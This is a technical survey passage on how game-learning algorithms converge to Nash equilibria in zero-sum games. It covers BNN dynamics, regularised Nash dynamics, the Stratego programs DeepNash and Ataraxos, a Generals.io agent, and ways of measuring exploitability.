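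In *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022) explain why the standard proof for optimistic multiplicative weights fails under noise. The proof relies on the payoffs changing less and less as the policies settle, but noise makes successive payoffs differ even if the policies do not change. Their own method, mutation towards a reference, converges under noise to a point near the equilibrium, provided that no probability approaches zero. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) has since improved the best general rates for penalised methods to about 1/T with exact payoffs and T^(−1/7) with noisy ones.

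### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

A different way to avoid the penalty is to replace the replicator dynamics. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, revive a rule from evolutionary game theory, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics. Let k(a) be the advantage of action a, Q(a) − V, if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Then

dπ(a)/dt = k(a) − π(a) Σ_b k(b)

In the BNN dynamics, an action with an above-average payoff gains probability, and every action loses probability in proportion to how much it has. The gain is not multiplied by π(a), as it is in the replicator dynamics, so a rare action can recover quickly. On the unpenalised loop in the running example, x reaches 0.998. If action 2 is then better by Δ, x falls at a rate of 0.002Δ under the replicator dynamics and 0.996Δ under the BNN dynamics.

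The Lyapunov function is half the sum of the squares of k(a) over both players' actions. Call it Γ, with Γᵢ for player i's part, and let Sᵢ be the sum of player i's k(a). In a matrix game

dΓ/dt = −2 ( S₁Γ₁ + S₂Γ₂ )

because the terms in which one player's movement affects the other's payoffs cancel, as they did for the KL divergence. Zhang and Stella write the identity for one player's part in matrix games, but the cancellation needs both.

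Sᵢ is at least √(2Γᵢ), so 1/√Γ grows by at least 1 per unit of time. Since NashConv is at most 2√Γ, it is at most 2/t in any matrix game. This guarantees that NashConv falls to 0.01 by time 200, compared with time 1,046 under the guarantee for a fixed KL penalty in the running example.

But the damping is weak near the equilibrium because it is proportional to the advantages. With a constant step size τ, Γ levels off at order τ² even without noise. Zhang and Stella prove that if the step size shrinks as t^(−2/3), Γ also falls as t^(−2/3). NashConv then falls as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps.

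Their extension to games with several moves weights each information state by the opponent's reach probability and sums Γ over all states. This sum can rise when play is not at equilibrium, although they state that it always falls, so the proof for such games has a gap. Suppose a player can stop and lose 0.15, or continue. If it continues, the opponent picks one of 16 cards at random, and whatever the card, the player chooses between 1 and nothing. At first the player almost always stops and would almost always choose nothing after a card. As it learns to take the 1, continuing becomes more valuable, and its regret for stopping grows faster than its regrets at the 16 later choices shrink. The sum starts at about 0.042 and rises at a rate of about 0.002. The player still learns the right policy in this example.

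Noise pushes the policy towards uniform. An action whose true advantage is zero looks better than average about half the time, and the rule counts only those times, so every action seems slightly profitable. With two actions whose payoffs have independent errors of standard deviation σ, this push at equal payoffs is exactly a mutation term towards the uniform policy, with strength 1.13σ. The noise therefore acts as a penalty, although the method adds none explicitly.

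In the running example with σ = 0.1, the policies settle on average near x = 0.831 and y = 0.860. NashConv at that point is about 0.057, the same as with a KL penalty of η = 0.11. Zhang and Stella prove that an error floor exists and that it goes to zero as the noise does.

### The cost of tuning

Zhang and Stella argue that the main drawback of Regularised Nash Dynamics is having to choose η and the interval between changes of the reference, especially when the payoffs are unknown or change. They tested changing payoffs in rock-paper-scissors with noisy payoffs, moving a large bonus from one match-up to another in stages of 1,250 or 2,500 steps, either abruptly or gradually. The BNN method kept NashConv low after each change. Adaptively perturbed mirror descent, the squared-distance method with a moving reference, adapted more slowly, and no single combination of strength and interval worked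 well throughout.

They then trained neural networks on Kuhn poker while changing the bet size from 1 to 2, then −2, then 6. R-NaD oscillated, and the BNN version had consistently lower NashConv. With fixed rules, both methods converged on Kuhn and Leduc poker, and the BNN version was only slightly faster at the start. The penalised baseline sometimes finished with a lower NashConv across their fixed games, which they attribute to the noise floor.

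The result under changing payoffs has a structural cause, beyond poor settings. After a change, the reference still comes from the old game, and if it gives a newly useful action very little probability, the policy may take several rounds to start using that action. But the rules of poker or Stratego don't change during training, so this advantage matters mainly in other applications.

The evidence that tuning is hard in a fixed game is weaker. When Abe and colleagues added noise to their 2022 experiments with mutation, they lengthened the interval between references from 100 steps to 20,000. They also cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001, so the interval only doubled in learning time, from 10 units to 20. The large change was in the step size, which also has to be smaller under noise with BNN dynamics. In the running example, any η within a factor of a few of the best value worked nearly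 as well.

The neural version of the BNN method trains three networks, for the policy, the payoffs and the opponent's reach probabilities, each with its own step size. It also divides the policy update by π(a), which magnifies errors for rare actions, so it needs a floor on the probabilities. The BNN method removes η and the interval, but it loses exponential convergence in the inner loop and the ability to hold a policy near a chosen reference, such as human play. Noise also pulls its policy towards uniform, and there is no outer loop to remove this pull. The only remedy is to estimate payoffs better, for example by averaging more games per update.

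## Training neural networks in large games

The guarantees so far assume a table with a row for each information state. Stratego has too many information states for such a table, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about 10³³ ways and each piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. In 2022 Perolat and colleagues trained a neural network policy for this board game with Regularised Nash Dynamics, without search or human games. Their program, DeepNash, was the first large-scale use of the log-ratio penalty.

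### How DeepNash learns

The network's input describes the board, the types each hidden piece could still be, and the last 40 moves. One output, v, estimates the value of the position. Three others are policies, one each for placing pieces before play starts, picking a piece to move, and picking its destination. Recent copies of the network play against themselves, and a learner updates the weights from batches of 768 complete games.

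A win pays 1 and a loss −1, and the plain log-ratio penalty applies at every turn, with η = 0.2.

The learner then needs to know how good each position was. It uses v-trace, a method that Espeholt and colleagues developed in 2018 for a single learner, and works backwards from the end of the game. For a player's turn t, the value target is

target(t) = v(t) + ρ [ R + v(t′) − v(t) ] + c [ target(t′) − v(t′) ]

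Here t′ is the player's next turn, and R is the total reward the player receives before then, including the mirrored penalties from the opponent's turn. The factors ρ and c correct for the data coming from an older copy of the policy. Each is the probability of the intervening moves under the current policy divided by their probability under the older copy, capped at 1. If the policy has not changed, both factors are 1, the v terms cancel, and the target is the total penalised reward the player later received. Including the opponent's moves in R and in the ratio adapts the method to two players.

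The policy update is Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), which Hennes and colleagues introduced in 2020. A softmax policy plays action a with probability π(a) proportional to exp(l(a)), where the logit l(a) is the network's raw score for a. An ordinary policy gradient changes l(a) in proportion to π(a) [ Q(a) − V ], so it barely moves the logit of an action the policy rarely plays. NeuRD omits the factor π(a), which gives the replicator dynamics when the policy is stored in a table.

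The difference between NeuRD and an ordinary policy gradient is large near the edges of the policy space. In biased matching pennies, the row player's probability of action 1 reaches 0.998 on the unpenalised loop. If action 2 is then better by Δ, the log-odds of action 1 fall at the rate Δ under NeuRD and 0.004Δ under an ordinary policy gradient, which is about 250 times slower.

The learner also keeps a slowly moving average of the network's weights. This averaged network supplies the value targets and becomes the new reference at the end of each round. The switch between references is gradual, as in the 2020 experiments.

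The first 101 rounds lasted 10,000 steps each and later ones 100,000, so the stated total of 7.21 million steps comes to 163 rounds and 5.5 billion games. The published settings also list rounds of 35,000 steps after round 165, which a run of that length would not have reached. Training used 1,024 TPU nodes, 768 for learning and 256 for playing.

### Removing improbable mistakes

A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so even blunders keep some probability. A player who blunders with probability 0.1% per turn has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 turns, and Perolat and colleagues note that an opponent could prolong the game with waiting moves until that happened.

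In theory the moving reference removes such mistakes, because each round makes bad moves rarer. DeepNash's update rule works against this by blocking any change that would push a logit outside the range from −2 to 2. If the logits stayed within this range, the odds between two actions could not exceed e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and a policy over 20 legal actions could give its best action a probability of at most 74%. The logits can drift past the limit, because an update at one state affects others, so the actual distortion was probably smaller.

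Perolat and colleagues remove the mistakes with a policy filter that drops every action with probability below 3% and rescales the rest. It then goes through the remaining actions from most to least likely, rounding each probability up to a multiple of 1/16 until the total reaches 1. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.02 become 9/16, 5/16, 2/16 and 0. A fine-tuning phase applies a similar filter during training, with steps of 1/32, so that the value estimates describe the filtered policy.

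Other corrections apply only when the program plays. One removes a move if its estimated value is more than 0.05 below that of the current position, even when the opponent's hidden pieces are as favourable as possible. Another tracks opportunities that a piece declined. A Marshal would normally attack a known General, so a piece that did not is probably not the Marshal. Neither of these significantly improved DeepNash's win rate against a copy of itself without them, but Perolat and colleagues kept them because they prevented mistakes seen in games against people.

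### DeepNash's results

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games platform, and placed third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. It also won at least 97.1% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs.

Later evidence makes these results less impressive. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, when its final ranking listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents there also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

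Wins against the older programs are weak evidence of a program's strength. Five of the eight came from a 2012 university programming competition. The later program by Sokota and colleagues, which beat the strongest human player, won 97% to 99% of its games against those five, about the same share as DeepNash did.

### From moving references to plain policy gradients

DeepNash's training loop is complicated, and most of its successors use something simpler. Their starting point is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO collects games with the current policy and estimates each move's advantage A. If r is the new probability of the move divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

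min( rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good move's probability has risen by 20%, raising it further gains nothing, so the policy changes only a little before the program collects new games. The clipping does roughly the same job as Magnetic Mirror Descent's penalty for moving away from the previous policy. An entropy bonus with coefficient η supplies the pull towards a fixed, uniform reference.

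Researchers had long assumed that such generic methods fail in games with hidden information, so they designed three families of alternatives, based on fictitious play (training against an average of past policies), double oracle (training against a growing population of policies) and counterfactual regret minimisation. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tested that assumption in five large games where exploitability can be computed exactly. Over more than 7,000 training runs, none of the three families outperformed generic policy gradients.

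Holeček and Lisý report that the strongest policy-gradient method in that comparison was a version of Magnetic Mirror Descent with a fixed uniform reference, an entropy bonus and PPO-style clipping. Its target is therefore a quantal response equilibrium, yet it had lower exploitability than methods that target the Nash equilibrium. When training is limited, the error from unfinished learning can be larger than the error from the equilibrium shift.

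### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues applied this approach to Stratego with a program called Ataraxos. It uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them, and the reference policy for each network never changes.

For moves, the reference policy picks a movable piece uniformly at random, then one of its legal moves uniformly at random. A uniform choice over all moves would favour Scouts, which have more moves than other pieces because they can cross any number of empty squares. The program puts the penalty for moves in the loss, but for arranging pieces it adds an entropy bonus that covers all the placements still to come, which has the same effect as putting the penalty in the reward.

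The penalty strength at iteration t is 0.05/t^0.3 for moves and 0.1/t^0.3 for placements. The run lasted about 42,000 iterations, so the strength for moves ended near 0.002. The learning rate falls by a factor of 20, in line with the theory of the inner loop.

Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to an energy reserve. Lowering η too slowly left the program weak. Lowering it too fast brought rapid early gains, but then the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. In tests over three random seeds, removing the annealing of either η or the learning rate materially changed playing strength.

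During play Ataraxos also searches. A belief network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples such guesses, plays out each legal move 40 moves deep over a total of 1,000 simulations, and averages the resulting values q(a). It then takes one more step of Magnetic Mirror Descent:

π_new(a) ∝ [ exp(q(a)) μ(a)^0.002 π(a)^0.02 ]^(1/0.022)

If a move's value is 0.5 lower than another's, the search step divides its probability relative to the other move by several billion. This removes most blunders without a filter like DeepNash's.

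Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win. This was a much harder test than DeepNash's anonymous games on Gravon.

Ataraxos was also far cheaper than DeepNash. It learned from 163 million games in one week on 16 H100 GPUs, and the total cost, including the belief network, was under $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based on its corresponding author's recollection that training took two to three months.

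### Generals.io

The same method works in Generals.io, a real-time game in which two players expand armies over a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network with PPO and an entropy bonus for seven days on four GPUs. The opponent was always the current policy, and the only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

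The reference is therefore fixed and uniform. Straka and colleagues tried several hand-written policies as the reference and saw no improvement. They also dropped the KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and training stayed stable with clipping alone.

They set η to 0.05/(t+1)^0.2 with a floor of 0.001. The formula gives about 0.006 at iteration 39,000 and would reach the floor only after about 300 million iterations, so the floor had no effect. These values are not directly comparable with those of Ataraxos, because Straka and colleagues normalise the advantages in each batch, which usually means dividing them by their standard deviation. If so, the effective penalty in units of payoff is 0.006 times that standard deviation, and it changes during training.

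The exact schedule seems to matter less than Sokota and colleagues suggest. Three combinations of schedules for η and the learning rate gave similar playing strength, though each was run only once and all three lowered η over time. Straka and colleagues suspect that the range of values matters more than the shape of the schedule.

An earlier Generals.io program used potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the equilibria. In a test by Straka and colleagues, shaping gave the program a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and 90 after 48, but the final agent did not use it.

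That agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### R-NaD and Magnetic Mirror Descent in a learned model

These programs need hundreds of millions of games, which is practical only with a fast simulator. Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer needs fewer real games because it trains inside a learned model of the game. The model's input includes both players' actions, because otherwise it could not separate the rules of the game from the current opponent's habits.

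The policy learner inside the model is interchangeable, so Holeček and Lisý ran both R-NaD, with its moving reference, and Magnetic Mirror Descent with a fixed uniform one. For two larger games they estimated NashConv by training ten PPO opponents against each seat and taking the best result. This gives a lower bound on the true value. After 30,000 training batches the averages over ten seeds were:

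| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Mirror Descent | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Magnetic Mirror Descent in the learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| R-NaD in the learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

The moving reference did much better in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and worse in Battleship. These differences can't be attributed to the reference alone, because the two methods also have different update rules and Magnetic Mirror Descent used the same generic settings, from Rudolph and colleagues, for every game.

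In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, Holeček and Lisý could compute NashConv exactly. R-NaD in the learned model needed about a quarter as many real games as ordinary R-NaD to reach the same exploitability, and was still improving when training ended. Magnetic Mirror Descent levelled off at the same exploitability with and without the model. A fixed reference would cause this, but so could a limitation of the network.

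Training inside the learned model can also give worse results than training on real games alone. This happened in Leduc poker, where the model, with the standard settings, failed to distinguish the cards dealt at the start.

### Learning during play

The search step in Ataraxos improves the policy by a single update. Kubicek and colleagues instead continue training during play, with the trained policy as a fixed reference. A second network samples the hidden information that the opponent may hold, and the program learns by playing out many games from the resulting positions.

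Kubicek and colleagues adapt the resolving gadget, a device from poker programs, to limit the damage when the opponent's earlier moves differ from those assumed. Before each practice game, the opponent may either play on or stop and take the value it would have had against the old policy.

In the matching pennies variant, the policy wins 1 for matching on heads, 2 for matching on tails and nothing for a mismatch. If the old policy mixed evenly, an opponent who had chosen heads would expect to lose 0.5, and one who had chosen tails would expect to lose 1. If the new policy drifts to always playing tails, an opponent with heads loses nothing instead of 0.5 and plays on, while one with tails would lose 2 instead of 1 and stops. The practice games then contain mostly heads, which pushes the policy back towards heads.

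A very large game has too many of these positions to build explicitly. Kubicek and colleagues instead train a small temporary network to choose whether to stop or continue, and they weight each practice game by the probability of continuing.

In small games, test-time training substantially improved weak policies but slightly harmed strong ones because of sampling noise. In Battleship, the program with test-time training won over 80% of its games against an opponent without it. The fixed reference limits drift within each position's smaller game, but it does not bound the exploitability of the full policy that results from repeating the procedure at every decision.

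### What the proofs leave out

None of these programs satisfies the conditions of the convergence theorems. The proofs assume exact action values, independent policies and an update at every state. Sampled play updates only the states it visits, and Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent also discard three quarters or more of the sampled moves, keeping those with the largest estimated advantages. The penalty does not act on the discarded moves. Filtering made both programs much faster to train, but no theorem describes its effect on the equilibrium.

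The regularisation strengths also don't meet the known conditions for stability. At the end of Ataraxos's training, the entropy weight α was 0.002 and the weight β on the KL divergence from the previous policy was 0.1. This makes α(α + 2β) about 0.0004, far below the 1 that ordinary matching pennies requires. Clipping and the small learning rate presumably provide the missing damping, since both limit how far a policy can move in one update.

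*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game when players move in sequence and some information is hidden. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, not the final one, and does not extend to neural networks.

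The policies may also not have fully settled. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both play with an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations. In Generals.io the averaged network was rated higher than the latest one at every checkpoint from iteration 4,000, by a mean of 65 Elo points. A converged policy would gain nothing from averaging. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains skills against opponents that the current policy no longer meets in self-play, as would be expected if some cycling remained. The gain could also come from smoothing out the noise of individual updates.

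### Whether the shift matters for playing strength

The programs that play against people handle the shift in different ways:

| Program | Reference | η |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | replaced after each round, 163 rounds | 0.2 throughout |
| Ataraxos, placing pieces | fixed | 0.1, falling to 0.004 |
| Ataraxos, moving pieces | fixed | 0.05, falling to 0.002 |
| Generals.io agent | fixed | 0.05, falling to 0.006, on normalised advantages |

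The penalties in DeepNash and Ataraxos are closer in strength than their η values suggest, although DeepNash's η is a hundred times larger. In a matrix game, K rounds with a moving reference have the same guarantee as a single game with strength η/K. For DeepNash that is 0.2/163, or about 0.0012. Both programs therefore ended with a weak penalty, Ataraxos by lowering η and DeepNash by moving the reference.

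At such strengths, the shift at any single decision is small. Suppose one Stratego move wins one percentage point less often than another, a payoff difference of 0.02. With η = 0.002 and equal reference probabilities, the worse move is about 22,000 times less likely to be played. With η = 0.2 and a fixed uniform reference, it would be almost as likely as the better one.

The worst case over a whole game is harder to rule out. Ataraxos's self-play games lasted about 1,280 moves on average. For a game of that length with 20 legal moves per turn, the general bound on NashConv at η = 0.002 is about 8, which is four times the largest possible value. Small errors would add up this way only if an opponent could profit from nearly all of them, but the bound does not rule that out.

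The best direct evidence comes from the search step in Ataraxos. Ataraxos reached 2,218 Elo with the 0.002 pull towards the fixed reference and 2,174 without it. The 95% intervals overlap, so a penalty that weak did no measurable harm. Removing the pull towards the trained policy reduced its strength to 1,733 Elo, far below the 2,095 of the network without any search.

Ataraxos's success therefore shows that a fixed reference does not prevent superhuman play, provided η becomes small enough. It does not show that a fixed reference is better than a moving one, because Ataraxos also had a different network, better data efficiency and search, and nobody has trained the same program on Stratego with each kind of reference.

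Win rates may also be a poor way to detect the shift, because opponents rarely exploit a weakness they are not looking for. In 13-card Goofspiel, NashDreamer had an estimated NashConv of 0.17, compared with 0.36 for R-NaD trained only on real games, yet Holeček and Lisý found no difference in head-to-head results between NashDreamer and the methods without a learned model.

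## Checking what a run has reached

Head-to-head games can miss a large difference in NashConv, so checking a training run requires directly measuring how much a best response to the final policy would gain.

### Exact best responses in small games

In a matrix game, the best response is the action with the highest expected payoff against the opponent's policy. In a game with hidden information, the simplest way to find a best response is to try every plan, where a plan fixes one action for each of the player's information states. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) measures NashConv this way. A Kuhn poker player has six information states with two actions each, and so 64 plans. In Leduc poker, at least one player has 468 or more information states, and so at least 2⁴⁶⁸ plans, or about 10¹⁴¹.

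Working backwards from the end of the game avoids this explosion. At each information state, the program averages the payoff of every action over the histories that the player cannot tell apart, weighting each history by how likely the opponent and chance are to produce it. It keeps the best action and moves back to the previous decision.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, has checked and faces a bet. The second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack half the time, so the king is twice as likely as the jack. Folding loses 1. Calling loses 2 to the king and wins 2 from the jack, an average loss of 0.67, so calling is the best response. The first player can't see the opponent's card, so it has to make the same choice against both. If the calculation let it choose separately for each card, it would fold to the king and call the jack, for an average of zero,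 and the measured NashConv would be too high.

Rudolph and colleagues extended exact measurement to games with up to 27 million information states. They store policies in sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree, and compute payoffs from the rules as needed instead of storing them. One measurement takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

Published exploitability figures are not always directly comparable, because papers define the term in two ways. Rudolph and colleagues define it as half of NashConv, as does *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), while Leal uses it for all of NashConv. An exploitability of 0.06 in one paper can be the same result as 0.12 in another.

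### Training a best responder in large games

Stratego is too large for a backward pass over all its information states. But once the policy under test stops changing, its opponent faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, and a program can train a new network to beat it. The network's average winnings give an estimate of NashConv. No responder can earn more on average than a true best response, so the estimate is a lower bound. (Luck can still push a measured average above the true value, especially if a programmer trains several responders and picks the best from the same test games. Scoring the winner on fresh games avoids this.)

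The bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues tested a responder that combines a network with search and knows the probabilities of the policy it is attacking. On Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the neural-network version found 86% to 97% of the exact NashConv. They also tested it on a simplified form of two-player no-limit poker with about 4 × 10¹³ information states, against crude policies whose exact NashConv they could compute. It found 100% of the NashConv for a player who always folds and 99% for one who acts at random, but only 69% for one who always calls.

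An older tool, local best response, searches a few moves ahead and scores positions with a hand-written poker rule. It found 99% against the player who always calls, because its rule assumes the opponent will call, but only 65% against the random player. Both results are lower bounds, so the larger is the sensible one to report.

A low estimate can therefore mean a strong policy or a weak responder. To tell which, it helps to test the same responder against a bad policy whose NashConv is known, and to train the responder for longer to see whether its winnings still rise. The responder must also train on the original payoffs, without the penalty, or the estimate will be for the wrong game.

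*NashPG* (2025), which also refines its reference during training, tests every checkpoint in its larger games by training a new PPO opponent from scratch. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests a Liar's Poker program trained with R-NaD, using a separate responder for each seat, and describes the result as a lower bound.

### Why win rates are not a substitute

In biased matching pennies, a row player who always plays action 2 earns an average of 4.5 per game against a column player who chooses at random, while the equilibrium policy earns 0.692. A test based on average winnings against this opponent would rank the fixed policy far above the equilibrium one, although any opponent who notices the pattern can switch to action 1 and win 1 every game.

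Testing against the column player's equilibrium policy is no better, because every row policy, good or bad, earns exactly 0.692 against it. To expose a weakness, the opponent has to adapt to the policy being tested.

This also happens in practice. Timbers and colleagues trained a plain policy-gradient program on Leduc poker, and it lost 0.72 per game against a near-equilibrium policy computed with CFR+. Best responses would have won 2.39 per game from it, averaged over the two seats, so it was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random.

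*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) applied local best response to poker programs that included the second- and third-placed entries in that year's computer poker competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand and so loses 0.75 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The programs that treated similar hands as identical lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to their worst-case opponent.

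Results between programs can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tuning against a fixed set of opponents can favour brittle programs that have learned those opponents' particular mistakes.

Win rates are still useful in very large games. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also recording how much training a responder needs before it starts to beat the program.

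### Signs of failure

A positive NashConv can come from the equilibrium shift or from unfinished learning. A second measurement separates the two: how much the players could still gain in the penalised game. In a matrix game each player's possible gain is

η KL(π, π̃), where π̃(a) ∝ μ(a) exp(Q(a)/η)

and π̃ is the smoothed best response to the opponent's current policy. In a game with several moves and the plain penalty, the backward pass computes the gain if it replaces the highest action value at each state with η log Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/η).

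In the running example with a uniform reference and η = 1, the uniform pair has a NashConv of 4.5 and a penalised gain of 3.14. At the shifted equilibrium, they are 0.455 and 0. Once the penalised gain is close to zero, more training at the same settings cannot lower NashConv.

| What NashConv does | Likely cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at a level above zero | A fixed reference has shifted the equilibrium | Penalised gain is near zero; halving η roughly halves the level | Lower η gradually, or move the reference |
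| Swings up and down without shrinking | η is too small for the payoff scale or the step size | The swings die out with a smaller step | Smaller steps, a larger η or rescaled payoffs |
| Jumps whenever the reference changes, by as much in late rounds as in early ones | The inner loop is too short | Penalised gain is still large at the end of a round | Longer rounds and a gradual switch |
| Reaches zero on a game whose equilibrium is uniform | The test cannot show the shift | Uniform play already has a NashConv of zero | Test on a game with unequal probabilities |
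| Reaches zero, but different runs end at different policies | The game has many equilibria | Compare policies across runs | Same starting reference, smaller steps |

Sampling noise and errors in the value network can also keep the level above zero, but lowering η does not remove this floor and may raise it.

Cycling can begin abruptly as the penalty strength η decreases. Leal (2026), in *The Curvature Shadow*, ran R-NaD on Kuhn poker with exact values and 15 penalty strengths. All 14 runs with η between 0.15 and 0.80 reached a NashConv below 10⁻¹¹. At η = 0.10 the policies cycled, with a NashConv of 0.11. Reporting only a run's best checkpoint can hide this failure, because a cycling policy sometimes passes close to the equilibrium.

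NashConv can jump when the reference changes even if the inner solutions are exact, as it did for a round in the running example. But jumps that stay the same size over many rounds are a warning sign.

If uniform play is an equilibrium of the test game, a method can appear to have converged when it has only stayed where it started. One of Leal's six test games is matching pennies with an extra "safe" action that always pays the game's value, and uniform play is an equilibrium of this game. Multiplicative weights with no penalty scored a NashConv of zero on it because the method started at the uniform policy and never moved. In a version of matching pennies where the column player has two copies of one action, uniform play is not an equilibrium, and the same method finished with a NashConv of 2, the largest possible.

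### When a game has many equilibria

If a zero-sum game has more than one equilibrium, they all have the same value, and any mixture of two equilibrium policies for a player is also an equilibrium policy. The KL distance to one particular equilibrium can then stay large while NashConv is zero. Another of Leal's games shows this:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 3 | −1 |
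| **Row plays 2** | −1 | 1 |
| **Row plays 3** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The column player must choose action 1 with probability 1/3. The row player can use any policy of the form (c, 2c, 1 − 3c), with c between 0 and 1/3, and always earns 1/3.

With a fixed reference μ and a vanishing penalty, learning converges to the equilibrium closest to μ in KL divergence. For matrix games, the proof starts from the earlier result that, for every η, the shifted equilibrium π\* is at least as close to μ as every original equilibrium. As η goes to zero, the NashConv of π\* also goes to zero, so any limit of the shifted equilibria is an original equilibrium. By continuity, that limit is at least as close to μ as every other original equilibrium. The set of original equilibria is convex and KL divergence is strictly convex in its first argument, so only one equilibrium can be closest, and the shifted equilibria converge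 to it.

With a uniform reference, the closest equilibrium is the one with maximum entropy. In the game above, that equilibrium has c = 0.218, which gives the policy (0.218, 0.436, 0.346). With a cautious reference of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the closest equilibrium has c = 0.064, and the row player chooses the safe action 81% of the time.

A moving reference makes the same selection in this game, even though η stays large. Whatever the column player does, the row player's action values satisfy

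Q(1) + 2Q(2) − 3Q(3) = 0

Each update adds a multiple of Q to the log-probabilities and pulls them towards the log of the reference. If the policy starts at the reference, the quantity log π(1) + 2 log π(2) − 3 log π(3) therefore never changes, even when the reference is reset to the current policy. From a uniform start it stays at zero, which is its value at only one equilibrium, c = 0.218.

The same argument works in any matrix game with an interior equilibrium. Each direction in which the equilibrium policy can vary gives one conserved quantity, and together these quantities give exactly the conditions for minimising the KL divergence to the first reference.

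### Leal's comparison of learning methods

Leal ran six methods on six small games with known sets of equilibria, using exact values and a uniform start. The table gives the probability that identifies each equilibrium within its set. In Kuhn poker this is the probability that the first player bluffs with the jack, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium if the other choices match it.

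| Game | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with a safe action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The 3×2 game above | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 |
| A game with a two-dimensional set | 0.161, 0.256 | 0.162, 0.257 | 0.246, 0.135 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 |

To check that this did not depend on the choice of games, Leal generated 180 random ones, each made by adding one, two or three safe actions to a 2×2 game with a single mixed equilibrium. R-NaD and CFR+ both converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94%. All these games have an interior equilibrium, so the conservation argument already predicts R-NaD's result, and the experiment mainly confirms that the program is correct.

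The behaviour of CFR+ is harder to explain. More training does not bring it closer to maximum entropy. On the 3×2 game, its answer moved from 0.272 after 2,000 iterations to 0.283 after 200,000, while its NashConv kept falling. The cause remains unknown. A common explanation is CFR's rule of treating negative regrets as zero, but when Leal replaced that rule with a softmax, the result moved even further from maximum entropy.

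R-NaD's success on the random games depended on the payoff scale. With a step size of 1 in every game, it cycled on about half of them. Dividing the step size by the range of the payoffs made it converge on all 180.

Leal also tried a fixed uniform reference on Kuhn poker. As η fell, the policy moved towards the maximum-entropy equilibrium, as the derivation predicts. But when η was below about 0.2, the players began to cycle, which made NashConv rise sharply. A learner with a fixed step size cannot follow the shifted equilibria all the way to the limit η → 0.

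The starting reference affects which equilibrium a run reaches as much as the method does. When Leal biased R-NaD's first reference towards betting in Kuhn poker, the runs still reached exact equilibria, but their bluffing frequency ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. With a very strong bias, the runs' bluffing frequency fell again, while that of the equilibrium closest to the starting reference kept rising.

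### What remains a conjecture

Leal conjectures that R-NaD always converges to the equilibrium closest to its first reference. This is unproven for games with several moves, where an action's value also depends on the player's own later choices, so the cancellation behind the conserved quantity no longer holds in general. Kuhn poker is the only such game in the study, and it is also the one where R-NaD's policy falls short of the maximum entropy, reaching 99.7% of it.

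In *The Curvature Shadow*, Leal attributes the gap to the size of η. Lowering η from 0.80 to 0.18 shrank the gap from 0.022 to 0.012, but the gap stopped shrinking at η = 0.15, just before the cycling began, and never reached zero. As further evidence, Leal offers the formula √(2δ/κ) for the gap, where δ is the missing entropy and κ is the curvature of the entropy peak. But this formula holds for any equilibrium near a smooth peak, whatever put the policy there, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

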